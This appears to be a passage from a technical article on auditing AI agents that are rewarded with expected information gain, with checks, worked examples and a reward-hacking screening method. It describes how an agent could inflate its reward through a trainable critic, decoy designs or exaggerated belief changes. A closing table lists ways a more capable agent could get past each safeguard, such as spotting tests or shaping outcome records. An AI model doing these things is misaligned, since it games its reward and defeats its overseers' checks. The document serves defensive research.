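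Bracketing the expected information gain between a lower and an upper bound reveals a badly trained network, but not a wrong model of the world. It also becomes uninformative when the true value is far above the highest value the lower bound can reach.

A lower bound can stop being a bound when it is modified to reduce random error. The Donsker–Varadhan lower bound uses a critic, a network that scores pairs of hypothesis and result. It takes the average score of real pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of mismatched pairs. A critic that gives every pair a score of 20 gets 20 − 20 = 0, which is correct. A variant called SMILE reduces random error by capping the scores in the second term. With a cap of 5, the same useless critic gets 20 − 5 = 15 nats for any design, including the coin. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out that a critic trained to maximise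 the capped quantity could raise it without limit, which is why SMILE trains its critic on a different objective. An agent that was rewarded with the capped value and could train the critic would be able to raise its reward in the same way.

### 3. Re-estimate the chosen design with fresh samples

The estimate for a winning design tends to be too high, a problem that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls the optimiser's curse. Re-estimating the design with fresh samples corrects this. For the best of the 1,000 worthless designs described earlier, a fresh estimate would average zero instead of 0.32 bits. The check takes little computation because only the winner needs a new estimate.

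If even that takes too much computation, the developer can shrink the winning estimate towards the average. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts over successive rounds, keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of each estimate's distance from the average, where τ is the spread of the true values and s is the noise. If τ is 0.05 bits, s is 0.1 bits and the average is 0, the winning estimate of 0.32 bits shrinks to 0.064 bits. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three definitions of the winner's curse and concludes that the right correction depends on the experimenter's aim and the size of the effects.

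The agent must not see the fresh samples before it chooses. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested The AI Scientist v2, a system that runs machine-learning research by itself and shows test results to the component that selects experiments. In 200 trials with five candidates each, the system chose the top-ranked candidate 82% of the time when training and test results agreed (the control condition). Its choices shifted significantly in the other condition, which indicated that they depended on the test results.

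Fresh samples do not remove a fixed bias, so the learned marginal that overrates the coin will overrate it again. The developer should also retrain the network and vary how the program scores it. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found one case where the same code, data and random seed gave an estimate of −0.064 nats on one computer and 0.623 on another. Across their main tests, with the same trained critics, one way of forming the mismatched pairs gave estimates 70% to 74% as high as two other ways.

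### 4. Plant decoys and search for more

A decoy is a design whose true value is zero by construction, such as question C. The developer can make one from any experiment by shuffling the simulated results so that none stays with the hypothesis that produced it. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used shuffled pairs to set a floor of 0.008 to 0.038 nats, depending on the estimator, and ignored estimates below it. If an agent has 300 independent chances to choose a decoy and never does, the developer can be 95% confident that it would choose one less than 1% of the time under the same conditions.

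Planted decoys reveal only the errors that the developer thought of. A search program can look for other errors by maximising the gap between the agent's estimate and a trusted lower bound. In the learned-marginal example, the planted coin scores 0.737 bits, while a search through many coins finds one that scores 2.33 bits.

A quick filter can speed up the search. Guo scores an experiment by how much its predicted result varies across the hypotheses. The variance in the probability of a "yes" or of heads is 0.16 for B, 0.105 for F and zero for the coin. A two-outcome experiment with zero variance always has an EIG of zero. With 100 explanations and 200 experiments, Guo's program computed all the variances in 10 microseconds.

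Decoys cannot reveal underestimates. An agent that never chooses the coin may still wrongly ignore question E, which asks whether any of the eight listed components is at fault.

### 5. Add up the claimed gains

Finally, the developer adds up the gains an agent claims over an episode and compares the total with the agent's initial entropy, which is 3 bits in the running example. This check can catch repeated coin flips and beliefs that swing back and forth.

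The agent must compute each claim from its beliefs at the time. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) proves that two experiments together never give more expected information than the sum of their separate expected gains. An agent that scored six repetitions of question B from its original beliefs would claim 3.19 bits, although the answers can provide at most 1. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so one total slightly above 3 bits may be luck. Under a correct model, a total of 30 bits has a probability of at most 10%.

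Small overestimates can stay under the limit. For example, ten coin flips, each overestimated at 0.2 bits, add up to only 2 bits. The limit also does not apply when the unknown keeps changing, as when each new flip creates something new to learn.

Comparing claimed gains with outcomes can catch some of what the total misses. *CruxBench* (2026) records a forecaster's belief about a main question just before and just after a related question resolves. It measures the value of the related questions by the average divergence between the two beliefs, which varies less than the drop in entropy when the changes are small. An agent that claims 0.5 bits per question is overestimating if the measured average is 0.1. An agent rewarded for divergence could inflate this measure by exaggerating its changes in belief, so the developer should instead use the log-probability the agent assigns to the true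 answer wherever that answer is known.

### One audit worked through

Suppose an agent can choose questions B, C and F and uses a learned marginal. The marginal is accurate for B and F but gives the coin a 90% chance of heads. The auditor checks the estimates against exact values only for B and F.

| Check | Agent's estimate or choice | Auditor's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact values for B and F | 0.531 and 0.483 | 0.531 and 0.483 | Pass |
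| 2. Bounds for the chosen design, C | 0.737 | 0 | Fail |
| 3. Fresh estimate of C from 10,000 results | 0.737 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | Pass |
| 4. 100 choices among B, C and F | C every time | C is a decoy | Fail |
| 5. Total after five flips | 3.68 | Limit of 3 | Fail |

An auditor who ran only checks 1 and 3 would have approved this agent. The fix is simple here because a program can sum over all eight hypotheses instead of using a learned marginal.

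Suppose that, after the repair, the source behind question B answers by flipping a coin, as in the earlier example. The first four checks pass because they all use the agent's model, which still treats the source as reliable. The auditor can find the error by asking B once in each of 25 cases where the true hypothesis is known. The agent expects the log-probability of the truth to rise by 0.531 bits per answer, but the measured average will be about −0.74, with a standard error of 0.32. If the fault were in the cable that nobody listed, even this test would miss it unless one of the known cases involved a cable.

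### Limiting what the agent can gain

The agent should not be able to train or alter the model that calculates its information reward. Dou's frozen copy of a language model met this condition. However, the developer should freeze the rule for updating beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. A model that always started from 1/8 for each hypothesis would give the agent a full bit of reward every time it asked question A. A separate program can store the evidence and apply the frozen rule. This approach requires running a second model, and that model's mistakes remain until someone replaces the model. The agent can also still look for inputs that the model misjudges.

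Tying the reward to task outcomes reduces what an agent can gain from a false belief. Hu and colleagues reward belief in the known correct answer, which limits training to tasks whose answers are known. An agent that pursues only task performance may learn too little. In one of Guo's tests, agents had to identify which of six hidden mechanisms explained a classifier's results. After one experiment, an agent that chose experiments by expected accuracy was right 62% of the time, while one that maximised EIG was right 93% of the time. A compromise is to keep the information bonus but cap its total at the initial entropy.

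A list of permitted designs, enforced outside the agent, rules out actions such as switching off substations. It also leaves the agent fewer errors to exploit. With noise of 0.1 bits in the estimates, the best of ten designs that give no information appears to give 0.15 bits, about half as much as the best of 1,000. But the list can also exclude informative designs. Without question A, for example, the best remaining question gives 0.531 bits instead of 1.

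EIG does not measure harm, so the agent needs a separate check for harm, like the guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal. The check's false alarms will block some useful experiments, and it can also miss harmful ones. If it misses 1% of 1,000 harmful designs, ten get through. An agent that always picks the design with the highest estimated EIG will choose one of those ten if it has the highest estimate.

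An agent could choose at random from the top 1% of a list of designs instead of taking the best. This makes it less likely to choose a harmful design because of an error in its estimates. If harmful designs make up 0.01% of the list, it would choose one at most 1% of the time. The agent gives up the difference in estimated information gain between the best design and the average of the top 1%.

### Designing for a model that may be wrong

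The robust method in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (March 2026) treats the choice of experiment as a game against an imagined adversary. The adversary sees the probabilities with which the experimenter picks designs, but not the design actually drawn. It may change both the prior and the likelihood, as long as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the experimenter's model, averaged over designs, stays within a budget. Without a budget, it could make every result unrelated to the unknown. The experimenter then maximises the information that remains after the adversary's worst change, which is

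$$I_\alpha(\xi)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log_2\sum_y\Big(\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, expresses trust in the model. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary EIG, and as α approaches 0, every design becomes worthless. At α = 0.5, question B falls from 0.531 to 0.322 bits and F from 0.483 to 0.278. Question A stays at 1 bit because the adversary cannot use answers that have zero probability under the model. The coin stays at zero. The experimenter also updates more cautiously, by raising the likelihood to the power α. At α = 0.5, a "yes" to B raises the probability of the first four hypotheses to 0.75 instead of 0.9.

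In simulations where the assumed noise was wrong, ordinary posteriors were overconfident, and smaller values of α corrected this. With the best design for each α, the typical error of the final estimates fell from 0.106 to 0.071 in an A/B test but only from 0.257 to 0.247 in a regression.

The robust objective still needs an estimator, so the paper adds a guarantee from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average performance of a random choice. With probability at least 1 − δ, and enough inner samples,

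$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[I_\alpha]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat I_\alpha]-\frac{\lambda L^2C^2}{4N}-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+2\ln(2/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

Here π is the distribution over designs, π₀ is a starting distribution chosen in advance, Î is the estimate, N is the number of outer samples, and L and C are constants of the problem. The best π under this bound gives each design a probability proportional to π₀ exp(λÎ), so λ sets how strongly π favours designs with high estimates.

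On a regression with ten adjustable settings and 16 inner samples, this method fell short of the best design by 0.077 nats with N = 16 and by 0.018 nats with N = 256. Ordinary gradient search fell short by 0.327 and 0.282 nats, respectively. The method's advantage was about as large with the ordinary EIG, so it did not come from the robust objective.

It probably did not come from random sampling either. The experiments used λ = 10⁶, at which two designs whose estimates differ by 0.0001 nats differ in probability by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so sampling nearly always picks the design with the highest estimate. With N = 256, the middle term of the bound is also about 977 L²C², which makes the guarantee useless unless the constants are tiny, so the results support the search method more than the guarantee.

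The paper warns that the method can be too conservative and leaves open how to adjust α as data arrive. The method's adversary represents errors in the model of the world, so the method does not directly protect against an agent that exploits its estimator.

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to decisions. An expert names the inputs that might vary, such as a patient's cholesterol reading, and how far they might vary. The agent then seeks information about which decision is best under the worst variation in that range. In synthetic tests with three possible decisions, this method gave better average and worst-case outcomes than five other methods when inputs varied. When they did not vary, ordinary information gain about the best decision did better. Agents using ordinary information gain became confident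 faster, but in decisions that small changes could overturn. Low entropy about a decision therefore does not show that the decision is safe. On medical data, the robust method performed worse when the assumed range was very large.

### Screening what the agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses an agent's current values to decide which experiences it may learn from. The agent first trains on data without reward hacking to get a reward model, which predicts immediate reward, and a value function, which predicts later reward. It then handles each new experience in four steps.

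1. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, accept the experience.
2. Otherwise, train two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without it.
3. Score both copies with the current reward model and value function, held fixed.
4. Keep the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

In one test, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives a reward of +5 each time the agent steps on it in a way that moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns to use the tile scores worse by the agent's existing values, so the agent discards the experience.

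Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, the ordinary agents hacked their rewards, while the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Screening made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step was unreliable, because by the time its behaviour changed, its value function already favoured the hack.

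Much of the protection comes from the clean starting data. In the box test, 300 training steps on clean data were enough for protection in every run, and the method gave no protection without them. An agent trained on a reward model that was frozen after the clean training, with no screening, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Screening mattered where the frozen model contained errors.

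Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are within ε of the true performance, the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. They did not test information rewards, and the method would only partly carry over to them. An information reward depends on what the agent already knows (question A gives 1 bit the first time and nothing after that), so the reward model would need the agent's beliefs as an input. A belief that swings between 0.5 and 0.9 produces divergences of 0.531 and 0.737 bits. Genuine answers to question B can produce the same values, so the method's first step might accept the swings without further checks.

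An overestimate that was there from the start is even harder to catch. If the clean data include coin flips that earn a reward of 0.737 bits, the agent's current values already favour the coin. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for the boat race, where the reward model would learn to value the items that the boat collects. The method looks more useful against a hack that appears later and earns far more reward than usual, such as a delusion box that gives 10 bits per step. The method would need scores accurate to within about 0.27 bits to reject a change that replaces one use of question B with a coin flip. To get that accuracy, a developer would need trusted values, for example from exact computation.

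### When the agent is more capable than the checker

The decoys and the check for harm are likely to fail first, because they depend on the checker noticing what the agent notices. Opryshko and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since a capable agent may find behaviour that its reward model wrongly scores highly. The table gives the main way around each safeguard, based on argument rather than experiments.

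| Check or safeguard | What a more capable agent could do |
|---|---|
| Exact values on small problems | Behave well only on problems that look like tests, if it controls the estimator |
| Lower and upper bounds | Choose designs for which the bounds are too far apart to help |
| Fresh samples | Exploit fixed biases, which new samples repeat |
| Decoys and searches | Recognise the decoys, or find errors that a weaker search missed |
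| Total of claimed gains | Keep false claims just below the limit |
| Frozen belief model | Find inputs that the model misjudges |
| Reward tied to outcomes | Influence how people record the outcomes |
| Permitted designs | Combine harmless designs into a harmful plan |
| Check for harm | Propose plans whose harm the checker cannot foresee |
| Sampling from the best designs | Fill the list with designs that serve its purpose |
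| Screening with current values | Find behaviour that those values wrongly favour |

The checks based on arithmetic are more reliable, provided the developer controls the samples, the belief model and the records. A valid lower bound remains valid when a more capable agent proposes the design, and the developer can sum the claimed gains without understanding the agent's plan. But the bounds hold only under the model that defines the EIG, and a checker who knows less than the agent may not be able to tell whether that model is right.
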